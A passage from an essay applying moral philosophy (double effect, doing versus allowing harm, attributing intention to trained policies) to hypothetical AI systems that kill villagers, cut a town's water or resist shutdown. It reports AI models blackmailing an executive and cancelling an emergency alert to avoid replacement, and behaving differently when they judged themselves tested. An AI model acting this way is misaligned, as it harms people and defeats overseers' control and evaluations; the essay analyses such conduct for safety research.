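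Fischer and colleagues object that this definition misclassifies some cases. One of their examples closely resembles version B. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, but Sam is there. Jack invents a story about live music at a coffeehouse to get Sam to drive there, knowing that drunk drivers are racing nearby and that one of them will kill Sam. Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency. But Jack only needs Sam to leave the room, and the crash doesn't further that aim, so Fischer and colleagues think his motives have the same structure as the strategic bomber's. They don't claim that what he does is permissible.

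They seem to be right about Jack's aim, which would have been met just as well if Sam had arrived safely. But the AI's aim in version B would also have been met if the villagers had survived in a coma. The main difference is that Sam dies after leaving the library, through a separate chain of events, whereas a single poison both disables and kills the villagers. This makes the villagers' deaths feel closer to the plan, but it isn't obvious why it should make them more intended.

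Another objection is that Quinn's distinction depends on luck. Suppose a terror bomber aims at a school, misses and destroys a hospital. Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn must call this indirect agency, because what the bomber intended for the people in the school did not happen and so did not contribute to anyone's harm. That would be a poor way to classify AI systems, because an AI that tried to poison the petitioners and killed some campers by mistake would be just as dangerous to the petitioners as before.

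Fischer and colleagues also doubt that direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency. In one of their cases, we ask Mary to carry a box away from some valuable books without telling her that it contains a bomb. In another, we carry the bomb away from the books ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. She dies in both cases. Quinn's account treats the first killing as direct and the second as indirect, but they seem equally bad. Fischer and colleagues say that the second seems so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects to Quinn's justification on different grounds, arguing that people can do seemingly permissible things for the very reasons he finds objectionable.

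McMahan proposes what he calls a friendly revision of Quinn's principle. Quinn had limited the principle to acts that violate someone's rights, because otherwise it would count against summoning a person for jury duty. McMahan replies with the case of a man who sends his rich uncle out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping for a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle. Asking someone to close a window violates no right, so Quinn's principle gives no special reason against it, although this is the sort of scheme that double effect ought to condemn.

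McMahan's own version depends on what the agent intends and believes, so luck doesn't affect it. The agent must intend an effect on a person. It is enough if that effect is itself harmful, if the agent knows it is harmful under another description, or if he believes it will be sufficient, in the circumstances, for serious harm or a high probability of it. The AI in version B satisfies the last condition if it means to disable the villagers with a dose it forecasts will kill them. McMahan allows that the victim's guilt or consent can cancel the objection, and he permits the flame-thrower on that ground. But the villagers have neither attacked anyone nor agreed to be poisoned.

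This repair seems the most useful for investigating an AI. Investigators have to find out what effect on people the system was aiming at and what it predicted that effect would do to them, but they don't have to decide whether it wanted the villagers "dead" or "out of action". For the same reason, they don't learn whether the AI would have spared the villagers' lives if it had had a sedative.

### Using people and getting rid of them

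Quinn also distinguished two kinds of harmful agency, in a passage quoted in *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018). One kind "benefits from the presence of the victim", and the other removes an obstacle that the victim presents. Philosophers often call the first opportunistic and the second eliminative. Quinn held that both involve harm as a means.

We can usually tell opportunistic agency from eliminative agency by imagining that the victims had never existed. The terror bomber would have had no way to frighten the enemy, so his agency is opportunistic. The AI in version B would have run its plant without obstruction, so its agency is eliminative. The two can occur together, as when an AI poisons ten villagers to frighten the others into dropping their petition.

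Quinn suggested that killing people in order to use them (fatal exploitation) may be harder to justify than killing them to remove an obstacle or danger (fatal elimination). Jonathan Quong used a similar distinction to defend killing innocent threats, such as a person who is falling towards you and will crush you through no fault of their own. On his view, if you kill a bystander to save yourself, you use them as a survival tool, but if you kill the falling person, you only eliminate a danger. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) replies that there is no reason to believe that opportunistic killings, which use the victim, are worse in general, and that in some cases involving threats there is no intuitive difference. Michael Otsuka rejected the view that killing innocent threats is easier to justify than killing bystanders. According to *Refuting Otsukas MET* (Smith 2023), Otsuka compared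 killing the falling person to killing a bystander in order to eat her body.

Even if Quinn and Quong are right about people who fall on us, their argument does little to excuse version B. The falling person will kill you unless you act, and you have a strong claim to your life. The petitioners threaten only the plant's output, and neither the AI nor its owners have a right to protect that output from a lawful petition. A gangster who murders a witness also removes an obstacle, but few people would think better of him than of a man who poisons his uncle for the inheritance.

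Neither an AI that exploits people nor one that removes them as obstacles is more dangerous in every case. An AI that benefits from people's presence has a reason to keep them within reach, and perhaps to seek out more, while one that removes obstacles mainly endangers the people trying to control it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 test appears to detect only exploitation.

### Calculating the AI's intention

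We can apply the counterfactual test of intention to version B. Suppose uninterrupted production is worth 100 to the AI and a shutdown is worth 0. If the AI spares the villagers, they have a 0.3 chance of shutting down the plant, so sparing them has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70. Killing them has a value of 100. To test whether the AI intends their deaths, we suppose that they will die even if the AI leaves the valve closed, and ask whether leaving it closed is then worth at least 100.

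As with the aircraft bomber, whether the deaths are a means depends on how we draw the causal diagram. In one diagram, the poison causes the deaths, and the deaths end the petition. In another, the poison causes both incapacity and death, but only the incapacity ends the petition.

| Guaranteed while the valve stays shut | If death ends the petition | If only incapacity ends the petition |
|---|---|---|
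| Nothing | 70 | 70 |
| The deaths | 100 | 70 |
| The incapacity | Not in the diagram | 100 |

Under the first diagram, the AI would have no reason to open the valve if the deaths were guaranteed anyway, so it intends them. Under the second, the chance of a shutdown would still be 0.3 even if the deaths were guaranteed. The AI would still open the valve, so it intends the incapacity, and the deaths are a side effect.

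The second diagram leaves out the fact that dead villagers cannot petition. Adding an arrow from death to incapacity corrects this. Guaranteeing either death or incapacity is then enough to raise the value to 100, so both count as intended under the test. But this shows only that the deaths *would have been enough* to end the petition, not that the AI needed them, since a coma would also have been enough.

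Timing can also change the test's result. Suppose the poison puts the villagers in a coma on Monday, the council votes on Wednesday, and the villagers die on Friday. If we guarantee Friday's deaths even when the AI leaves the valve shut, the villagers are well enough to attend the vote, so the value stays at 70 and the deaths count as a side effect. If the council postpones the vote until the following Monday, guaranteeing the same deaths raises the value to 100, and they count as intended. It would be strange if rescheduling the vote made the deaths intended, since a coma would have served the AI's purpose on either date.

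Ward and colleagues would use the AI's own causal model to choose the diagram, but even that model may not support only one diagram. A capable system could represent the coma, the deaths and the empty council chamber all at once, and it might not represent them as separate variables.

### Evidence that would settle a real case

Giving the AI another option may be easier than finding the right diagram. Suppose it could release a sedative that kept the villagers asleep until after the vote, as easily and reliably as the poison. An AI that gave any weight to their lives would choose the sedative, but one that gave them no weight would be indifferent, so we would learn little from a single lethal choice. The tester should therefore make the sedative slightly better for the AI, say worth 101 instead of 100. If the AI still chose the poison, that would suggest it gained something from the villagers'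 deaths that it could not get from their sleep.

That advantage might only be that death is permanent. If the villagers would wake up and have a 0.1 chance of shutting the plant later, the sedative would be worth about 91, and the AI could prefer the poison without caring about death for its own sake. Their deaths would then be a means in a fairly strict sense, because sleep would not have ruled out a later shutdown. If the AI still preferred to kill them when the sedative was just as permanent and slightly cheaper, we should suspect that their deaths were part of its goal, as in version A.

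The tester could also watch what the AI checks afterwards. Bennett's bomber only needs to know whether the enemy believes the civilians are dead. Similarly, an AI that aims only to end the petition might read the council's agenda and ignore the hospital's records. If it counted the survivors and poisoned them again after they had moved abroad and withdrawn their names, that would be strong evidence that it was aiming at their deaths.

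Checking for deaths is weaker evidence that an AI intends them when death is also a sign of something else. An AI might monitor the villagers' heartbeats because a stopped heart reliably predicts that someone will not attend the vote. To test for this, the tester could have some villagers survive but give up the petition, and have others continue with it while the AI's sensors showed no heartbeat. An AI that aimed only to stop the petition should leave the first group alone and act against the second once it noticed their names on the agenda.

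If the tests showed that the AI wanted only to incapacitate the villagers, that would offer them limited reassurance. A cheap sedative might save their lives, but it would leave them unable to object to anything else the AI did. It would be better to remove the AI's reason for interfering with the petition.

### Self-preservation and competition for resources

The same ambiguity affects a familiar argument about advanced AI, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself. Ward and colleagues illustrate the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot needs beans and a working espresso machine, and it needs to stay on until it has finished. If someone guaranteed that it would stay on, it would not need to resist shutdown, so by their definition it intends to prevent shutdown as a means to getting the coffee. Much the same would be true if it were making paint or looking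 for a cure for a disease.

This argument gives the robot a reason to keep people away from the switch, but not necessarily a reason to kill them, because locking a door might be enough. Suppose that, as at the plant, success is worth 100 points and people have a 0.3 chance of preventing it. Locking the door loses the robot 2 points and lowers that chance to 0.05, so it is worth 95 − 2 = 93. Suppose also that killing the people would remove the risk entirely. If the robot loses 10 points for killing them, that option is worth 90, so it locks the door. If it loses only 5, killing is worth 95, so it kills them. The motive is self-preservation in both cases, but whether anyone dies depends on the other options and on how much weight the robot gives to human life.

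People can also be in an AI's way without opposing it. The man in Foot's cave blocks the exit only because he is stuck in it. Competition for resources could put whole communities in his position, though these cases show that it doesn't have to.

| What the AI wants | What it does | If the people left unharmed | How their deaths come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore under a village | Gasses the village before digging | It would have no need for the gas | In removing an obstacle |
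| Ore under a village | Digs while people are still in their houses | It would dig anyway | As a by-product |
| Water from a stream | Diverts the stream they drink from | It would divert it anyway | As a by-product |
| Material in human bodies | Kills people to collect it | It would follow them or look for others | As a means, by using them |

The AIs in the first two rows have the same motive but different plans. An AI that gasses the village to clear the site would have a reason to send more gas if some people stayed behind. One that simply starts digging would not, unless the people who remained slowed the work. As with the petitioners, offering the first AI an equally easy way to move the villagers would help to show whether it needs them dead or only gone.

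Unlike the petitioners, who might save themselves by giving up their petition, the people above the ore have no demand to withdraw.

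## Doing and allowing harm when an AI runs systems that keep people alive

The AI at the chemical plant kills by opening a valve, and an AI whose goal is to mine the ore under a village might kill by gassing the houses. An AI that already runs a town's water supply could kill as many people by stopping some of its usual work. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to let them be harmed, and criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to act. If these attitudes carry over to machines, an AI could obey a strict rule against killing and still leave a town without water.

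### Two distinctions that cross

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* treats doing and allowing as two ways someone can be responsible for a result they could have prevented. Philippa Foot distinguished them by the agent's relation to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. Someone who removes a barrier that would have stopped it, or who fails to step in, only allows harm. Inaction can sometimes count as doing, however. In Foot's example, an actor who doesn't turn up for a performance spoils it rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

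Fiona Woollard keeps Foot's idea of a sequence but asks whether the agent's behaviour is part of it or only a background condition. A missing barrier is normally just a condition, but on her account it can become part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. She thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if others may not intrude on them and we don't always have to use them for other people's benefit.

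Neither account depends on the agent's aim. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits a pedestrian has killed someone without intending to. Someone who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. Whether an agent does or allows harm is therefore a separate question from whether the harm is a means or a side effect. An AI that runs a water supply can illustrate this.

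| | Harm as a means | Harm as a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | Poisons the water so that the residents can't vote to replace it | Cleans the pipes with a toxic solvent because it is cheap |
| Allowing | Sees a chemical spill drifting towards the intake and leaves the intake open, because dead residents can't vote | Sees the same spill and leaves the intake open, because closing it would reduce output |

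The two AIs in the bottom row act the same way on the day of the spill. If the residents lost their vote, only the second would still have a reason to leave the intake open. If the spill disperses harmlessly, the first is more dangerous, because it might then use poison instead.

James Rachels used a similar case to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels asks us to agree that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction affects how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. For example, the police need less of a reason than other people to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police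 break-in is no better than a burglary. Quinn's reply seems right about justification, but Jones is still dangerous to live with, because he would have drowned the boy himself if he had found him conscious.

### Four ways for a supply to fail

Suppose an AI runs the water pumps for a desert town of 10,000 people. It could stop the pumps, let them wear out by ordering no spare parts, or divert the water to cool its own computers. Or, if the pumps had already failed for some other reason, it could tell neighbouring towns that all was well, so that their water tankers turned back. The residents die of thirst in each case, but these aren't all the same kind of act.

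Jeff McMahan developed the best-known test for whether someone who withdraws life-saving aid kills or lets die in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). On his view, the person lets die if they provided the aid themselves and it either needs more from them to continue or hasn't yet begun to work. Otherwise they kill. In one of his cases, a man phones his accountant to stop him from mistakenly donating a tenth of the man's income, which would have saved people in a poor village. McMahan counts this as letting the villagers die. In another, a man leaps from a burning building, and his enemy kills him by pulling away the net that a firefighter has set up below.

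Applying the test to an AI requires knowing whose aid it is withdrawing. The pumps and the water normally belong to the town or a water company, and the AI only operates them. An engineer who shut down the waterworks against his employer's wishes would not be withdrawing his own aid. But McMahan allows one person to act on another's behalf, so if the owner tells the AI to stop, the AI's act has the same status as the owner's.

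| What the AI does | If the supply belongs to others, who want it to continue | If the supply is its own, or its owner told it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the pumps | Does harm | Allows harm |
| Lets the pumps wear out | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Diverts the water to its computers | Does harm | Allows harm |
| Turns back other people's tankers | Does harm | Does harm |

Neglect counts as allowing harm in both columns, however wrong it is. McMahan holds that a mother who starves her baby lets it die. Many people would say she has killed it, but he thinks this is because they can see that she has failed in a duty. Similarly, someone who says that the AI "killed the town" by ordering no parts may be judging the neglect to be wrong without having noticed any difference in how the deaths came about.

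Philosophers disagree more about the diverted water. On Foot's account, the AI enables harm by removing a barrier between the residents and thirst, and enabling is a form of allowing. Timothy Hall puts such cases in a separate category, denials of resources, and thinks their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also recognise a third category, enabling, and hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

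Turning back the tankers is the only one of the four cases in which it doesn't matter who owns the pumps, because the aid comes from someone else. Matthew Hanser calls this preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally like allowing harm only if the resources the victims need belong to the agent, and the water in the tankers doesn't belong to the AI. This case is also the most worrying for emergency planners. Spare pumps and tankers are a good defence against an AI that has only stopped or neglected its own pumps, but an AI that turns tankers back is already responding to rescue attempts by blocking them.

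*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) raises a strong objection to the test. McMahan wanted his distinction to be morally neutral, so that it could explain why some acts are wrong without assuming that they are. But he asks whether the aid uses resources that "properly belong" to the person withdrawing it, which seems to mean resources that the person may rightfully withdraw. The paper objects that, in a solid sense, a person who pulls a plug does the same thing whoever owns the machine.

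The proposed alternative ignores ownership. Roughly, an agent lets something happen if it would still have happened had the agent made no decision. A mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, because the baby would also have gone unfed if she had been unconscious. If the pumps would have kept running without the AI's decision, stopping them causes the deaths. Diverting the water or turning back the tankers also causes them, and only neglect counts as allowing them. This test is cleaner for an engineer because it doesn't require settling who owns what, but it depends on knowing what would have happened if the AI had decided nothing.

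McMahan himself questioned how much the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally. Suppose we must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. He found it hard to believe that how we act on one occasion could matter more than all the extra life that would be lost if the two died.

### Duties to act and the *Bland* case

In criminal law, liability for doing nothing depends on whether the person had a duty to act, so it can be decided without settling whether neglect is as bad as killing. Under section 2.01(3) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person can be liable for an omission without any accompanying action only if the offence is defined to include it, as with failing to file a tax return, or if "a duty to perform the omitted act is otherwise imposed by law".

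The second situation covers many people whose job is to keep others alive. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) says it includes duties from tort and contract law, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-203* gives two examples. A parent who deliberately withholds food from an infant can be guilty of murder, and a court convicted a building owner of manslaughter after he recklessly provided too few fire exits and his customers died. A company contracted to supply a town's water could be in a similar position if it recklessly let the pumps decay.

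The duty would belong to the company or its staff, since the AI is not a legal person. The Code also requires that the person be "physically capable" of the omitted act. If the company had removed the manual controls when it installed the AI, its engineers might be unable to restart the pumps. Prosecutors would then have to base their case on the earlier decision to remove those controls.

English law sometimes treats deliberately withdrawing life support as an omission. In the House of Lords case *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), doctors wanted to stop tube-feeding Anthony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. The Official Solicitor, who represented him, argued that this would be an act that caused his death and was meant to cause it. The judges rejected this argument. According to The Independent's *Withdrawing patient's treatment is lawful*, they ruled that ending life support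 is a lawful omission when responsible medical opinion supports it and the treatment is futile because the patient is unconscious with no prospect of improvement.

Lord Goff rejected a comparison with cutting a mountaineer's rope. He thought the doctors only had to decide whether to continue treatment, and no longer had a duty to continue it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that if they had no right to keep invading Bland's body without his consent, they could not breach any duty by stopping. Lord Lowry added that doctors who try a treatment and abandon it should not be worse off in law than doctors who never try it.

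The case also shows a court treating the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm separately from the distinction between doing and allowing it. Lord Lowry accepted that there was an intention to bring about Bland's death, but held that there would be no crime because there was no guilty act. He imagined a non-lawyer calling this "a distinction without a difference". The 2005 critique of McMahan partly supports this objection, since it treats removing a feeding tube as causing death and letting a bag of nutrition run out as allowing it. *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner 2018) partly defends the judges by arguing that "killing" has two senses, and that in one of them a doctor who withdraws treatment does not kill.

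*Bland* would give little protection to anyone who let an AI cut off a town's water. The doctors escaped liability because they had no duty to continue treatment, whereas the residents benefit from the water and want it. Lord Goff also distinguished a doctor who lets a patient die by switching off a ventilator from an interloper who does the same thing and so actively stops the doctor from keeping the patient alive. An AI that overrides a hospital's decision to treat someone is much more like the interloper.

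The Court of Appeal later set another limit in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). Surgeons proposed to separate two sisters, one of whom would die because she depended on the other's blood supply. The judges classed the operation as a positive act of invasive surgery rather than a withdrawal of treatment, even though it would kill her by ending that supply. They allowed it on other grounds.

### Controllers that always do something

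A court can often ask what a person did and, if he did nothing, whether he had a duty to act. The first question is difficult when an AI controls a machine. An AI running a pump may send it a number every second, and it is still producing an output when that number is zero.

Whether the AI causes deaths or allows them can then depend on how the pump is wired. One pump might run until it receives a command to stop, while another might run only if it receives a command to do so. If the test is what would have happened had the AI made no decision, an AI that lets the town go dry causes the deaths with the first pump and allows them with the second. It seems absurd that the type of switch should affect how seriously we take the AI's conduct.

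Jonathan Bennett distinguishes doing from allowing without asking whether the agent was inactive. On his view, an agent's relation to a result is positive (roughly, doing) if most of the ways it could have behaved would not have led to that result, and negative (roughly, allowing) otherwise. But this test is no more stable when applied to a controller. Suppose a valve has whole-number settings from 0 to 100, the town needs at least 60, and an AI chooses 30. The AI merely allows the shortage, because 60 of the 101 settings would leave people without enough water. If a wider pipe makes 20 enough and the AI chooses 10, it counts as causing the shortage, because only 20 settings would now lead to one. This would not trouble Bennett, who concluded that the distinction has no moral importance in itself.

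A constant output also doesn't show whether a system does harm or allows it. In one of Quinn's examples, a man who stays still lets dust settle on an electric circuit, causing an explosion that kills someone. Most people think he allows the death. Bennett answered with a man who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest and suffocates her by not moving, which seems much more like killing. A ventilator controller that keeps repeating a fatal pressure setting is more like the second case, although its output hasn't changed.

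AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to penalise systems for side effects. The penalty requires a baseline, which is a state of the world to compare with the one the AI has produced. Between about 2018 and 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three such baselines.

The first baseline is the starting state. It penalises changes the AI didn't cause, so an AI at the waterworks might try to stop residents from drinking water from the reservoir. The second is inaction, the state the world would have reached if the AI had never done anything. This can reward undoing good work. A robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. The third, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has happened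 so far, so the robot has no reason to put the vase back.

Stepwise inaction gives an AI no reason to cancel a harmful order it has already given. If the AI orders a valve on Monday to close on Friday, a penalty that counted effects far enough ahead would have applied on Monday. But leaving the order in place on Thursday is the same as doing nothing that day, so it carries no penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Jason Hanna, in which someone has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Hanna's cases suggest that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, but that she may not drive over an unconscious person on a narrow road to reach him in time. Her duty to stop her own earlier act from killing is stronger than a duty to rescue and weaker than the duty not to kill.

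All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is reasonably safe. The standard counterexample is an AI driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the crash is the baseline, almost any other damage looks acceptable. The same problem arises with a ventilator that stops when it receives no command.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made the choice of comparison explicit. They define the harm of an action as

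harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action)),

where U is how good the outcome is for the person affected. The average covers what might have happened under a default action, given what did happen. In their example, half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second kills 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. A system that looked only at survival would be indifferent between them, though most doctors would not be.

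This research predates current language-model agents and mostly used small simulated worlds or simple statistical models, but the problem of choosing a default remains. If the water AI's default is normal pumping, shutting down harms 10,000 people. If the default is sending no command to a pump that needs one, shutting down harms nobody, and ordinary pumping counts as a benefit. Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone how harmful the AI's decisions are by the AI's own assessment, so the people who deploy it should specify the default themselves.

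The most sensible default for a system that keeps people alive is the service it is supposed to provide. The law takes a similar approach, beginning with the duty. Under this default, stopping the pumps, neglecting them and diverting the water would all count as harm, however the pumps were wired. The drawback is that somebody has to define the service, including who goes short in a drought. Woollard has argued that applying the distinction between doing and allowing harm to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

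Whether the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to machines may depend on what justifies it. Kamm points out that a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human can, so if the ban on doing harm rests on the victim's status, it should apply to both. If it rests on the agent's own point of view, it may not cover a machine without subjective experience. Woollard's reasons concern what belongs to the victim, so they seem to apply whether a person or an AI takes the residents' water.

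### The cancelled emergency alert

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether an AI model would let a person die to protect itself. Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could read and send emails without approval.

In the blackmail scenario, the model oversees a company's email and has the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails show that a new executive is changing the company's direction, plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day, and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

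The researchers varied the models' reasons for misbehaving. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could produce harmful behaviour on its own. When they removed both, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. Direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those where its output described it as an evaluation.

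In the second, more extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with a lethal temperature and too little oxygen, and an automatic system has sent an alert to the emergency services. The model can cancel alerts, but its instructions allow this only for false alarms and forbid it in a real emergency. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, leaving the executive to die.

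Lynch and colleagues called the second scenario even more contrived than the first, and did not think anyone would currently give an AI such a role. They had deliberately closed off harmless ways for the models to protect their goals, and had put the important facts close together, which may have made the harmful option unusually obvious. They knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. The models they tested are now old. When Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, the misbehaviour had largely gone, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

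Cancelling the alert is like turning back the tankers. The model had not provided the rescue, and it was not acting on the company's behalf, because its instructions forbade it to cancel a real alert. This also answers the objection that the case is more like stopping the pumps because the company had put the model in charge of cancelling alerts. By McMahan's test, the model kills the executive. The ambulance had not yet arrived, but that excuses only people who withdraw their own aid. A security guard who did the same would have performed a positive act, so a court would not need to find a duty to act under section 2.01(3).

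Samuel Rickless would probably disagree. He holds that people who remove a barrier to an existing threat merely allow harm, and that malice distorts our judgement of cases such as the enemy who pulls away the net. The heat and lack of oxygen were already killing the executive. If the model had cancelled the alert to send the only ambulance to five other people, we might well say it let him die. Rickless's argument bears on whether the model does or allows harm, but it doesn't change the model's aim. A model that cancels the alert to avoid replacement is removing the executive as an obstacle, and so harms him as a means, even if a long stay in hospital would have served it just as well as his death.

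A simple change to the experiment would test whether models treat doing and allowing harm differently. The researchers could disconnect the automatic system, so that help would come only if the model sent the alert. The executive would be in the same danger and the model would have the same incentive to get rid of him, but it could let him die by staying silent instead of by cancelling an alert. If many more models let him die in that version, training them not to do harm would have left a large gap in protection wherever people depend on models to act.

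## Whether an intention belongs to the trained model or to its training

A model that cancels an emergency alert to avoid replacement behaves as if it had an aim, but nobody at the company that built it wrote that aim down. Its developers chose a way of scoring behaviour, and a training process adjusted the model until it scored well. Someone who asks what "the AI" intended could therefore be asking about any of these:

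- the developer, meaning the people who chose the scoring rule and ran the training
- the training objective, which is the formula that turns behaviour into a score
- the training process, which changes the model in response to its scores
- the learned policy that comes out of training
- a running copy, which is the policy at work in one place with its own instructions, inputs and memory
- a group of copies that exchange information or share a task

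The developers of the chemical plant's AI may want product without deaths but use a formula that counts only product. The policy may then learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores, like the CoinRun agent that was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the end of the level. Two copies of one policy can also differ, since one may have a map that shows the village and the other may not. Chiappetta and Mahari point out that developers decide how much memory, planning and access to tools a system has, and these choices affect how persistently it pursues a goal. A copy that keeps notes could follow a plan for weeks, but without notes it would lose the plan after each session. Copies can also act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

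### Selection without foresight

Training, like natural selection, keeps what worked without representing why. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Attributing this belief to the bear predicts its behaviour well, but the bear may not hold it, and natural selection certainly does not.

Philosophers distinguish a trait's function from anyone's intention. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On one widely held account, this is because pumping blood kept the animal's ancestors alive, which explains why the animal has a heart. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point with a child's toy that sieves balls by size. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for being small, not for being green.

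In version C, training likewise selects for cheap production, and the deaths are a by-product of dumping waste. In version B, where the AI poisons people to stop their petition, training may have selected for ending petitions, if poisonings that ended them scored higher. To tell these cases apart, we could ask whether training would still have produced the poisoning if poisoning had never affected a petition. This resembles the counterfactual test of intention, but it concerns the policy's history rather than what the policy would do now. A crude policy might keep poisoning the river after the council had rejected the petition. Ending petitions would then be the function of its behaviour but not its aim. A policy that has learned to plan might aim at something that never came up in training.

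The AI researcher Alex Turner made a related argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. People often assume that a system trained with rewards wants reward. Turner argued that reward instead strengthens whatever computation led to it. In the simplest version of a common training method, each action changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

change in θ = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action),

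where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient shows how to change θ to make that action more likely.

Suppose the plant's AI has a single adjustable number, θ, which sets its probability of dumping waste at 0.5. Under the usual formula for converting θ to a probability, the gradient after dumping is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the extra product earns a reward of 100 and the learning rate is 0.01, θ rises by 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of dumping rises to about 0.62. Nothing in the policy refers to reward, product or villagers, and the calculation did not include the deaths.

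Turner left open the possibility that a policy could pursue reward. A capable model that had learned how its developers scored it might do so, but we would need evidence about the model, not just the scoring formula, to know this. Similarly, a policy might not be indifferent to deaths even if the formula gives no points for them.

### Two policies that dump the same waste

Suppose two training runs produce two policies for the plant that both fit version C. The habit policy dumps waste because dumping earned rewards in training, and it has no model of the villagers. The forecasting policy models the river and the people who drink from it. When it has a map of the area, it puts the probability of deaths at 0.999, but it gives the deaths no weight. The table shows which Model Penal Code grade would fit each bearer if we judged it as we judge a person.

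| Bearer | Habit policy | Forecasting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who never checked where the waste went | Negligence | Negligence |
| Developer who read tests predicting near-certain deaths | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Training objective or training process | None | None |
| Learned policy | Negligence at most | Knowledge wherever a copy has a map |
| Running copy with a map | Negligence at most | Knowledge |
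| Running copy without a map | Negligence at most | Negligence at most |
| Group in which one copy has a map | Negligence at most | Knowledge, if that copy warns the one at the valve |

The developer's grade depends on what she knew, not on what the policy represents, so it is the same in both columns. The objective and the training process get no grade because neither forecasts anything and we cannot expect a formula to take care. If the formula should have included deaths, the people who wrote it are at fault for leaving them out.

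Foresight belongs most naturally to a running copy, because a policy makes forecasts only when it processes a particular input. Aims usually fit the policy better. On Nagel's description, an agent that aims at a harm is ready to adjust its conduct if the harm falls short of its aim, and all copies of a policy share that readiness. But an aim that comes from a copy's own instructions, such as GPT-4's aim of making the user say "banana", fits that copy better.

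It would be hard to tell the two policies apart by watching them. The forecasting policy gives deaths a weight of exactly zero, so its forecast never affects what it does with the valve, and it could behave just like the habit policy in every test involving the valve. But a tester could change the task, for example by asking each AI to predict admissions to the village hospital, which the forecasting policy should do much better.

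The tester could also look inside the network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through small grids to a goal square. Their probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A similar probe might find a representation of the villagers in the forecasting policy but not in the habit policy. It would not show whether the part of the policy that controls the valve had access to that information.

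The model also seemed to collect the key out of habit. It fetched the key every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. It may have learned to do this from text in which keys are usually worth collecting, though someone who saw only those runs might conclude that it wanted the key.

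### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system, without looking inside it, when doing so helps us predict what it does. We could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, for example, but it is easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises his view roughly as the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

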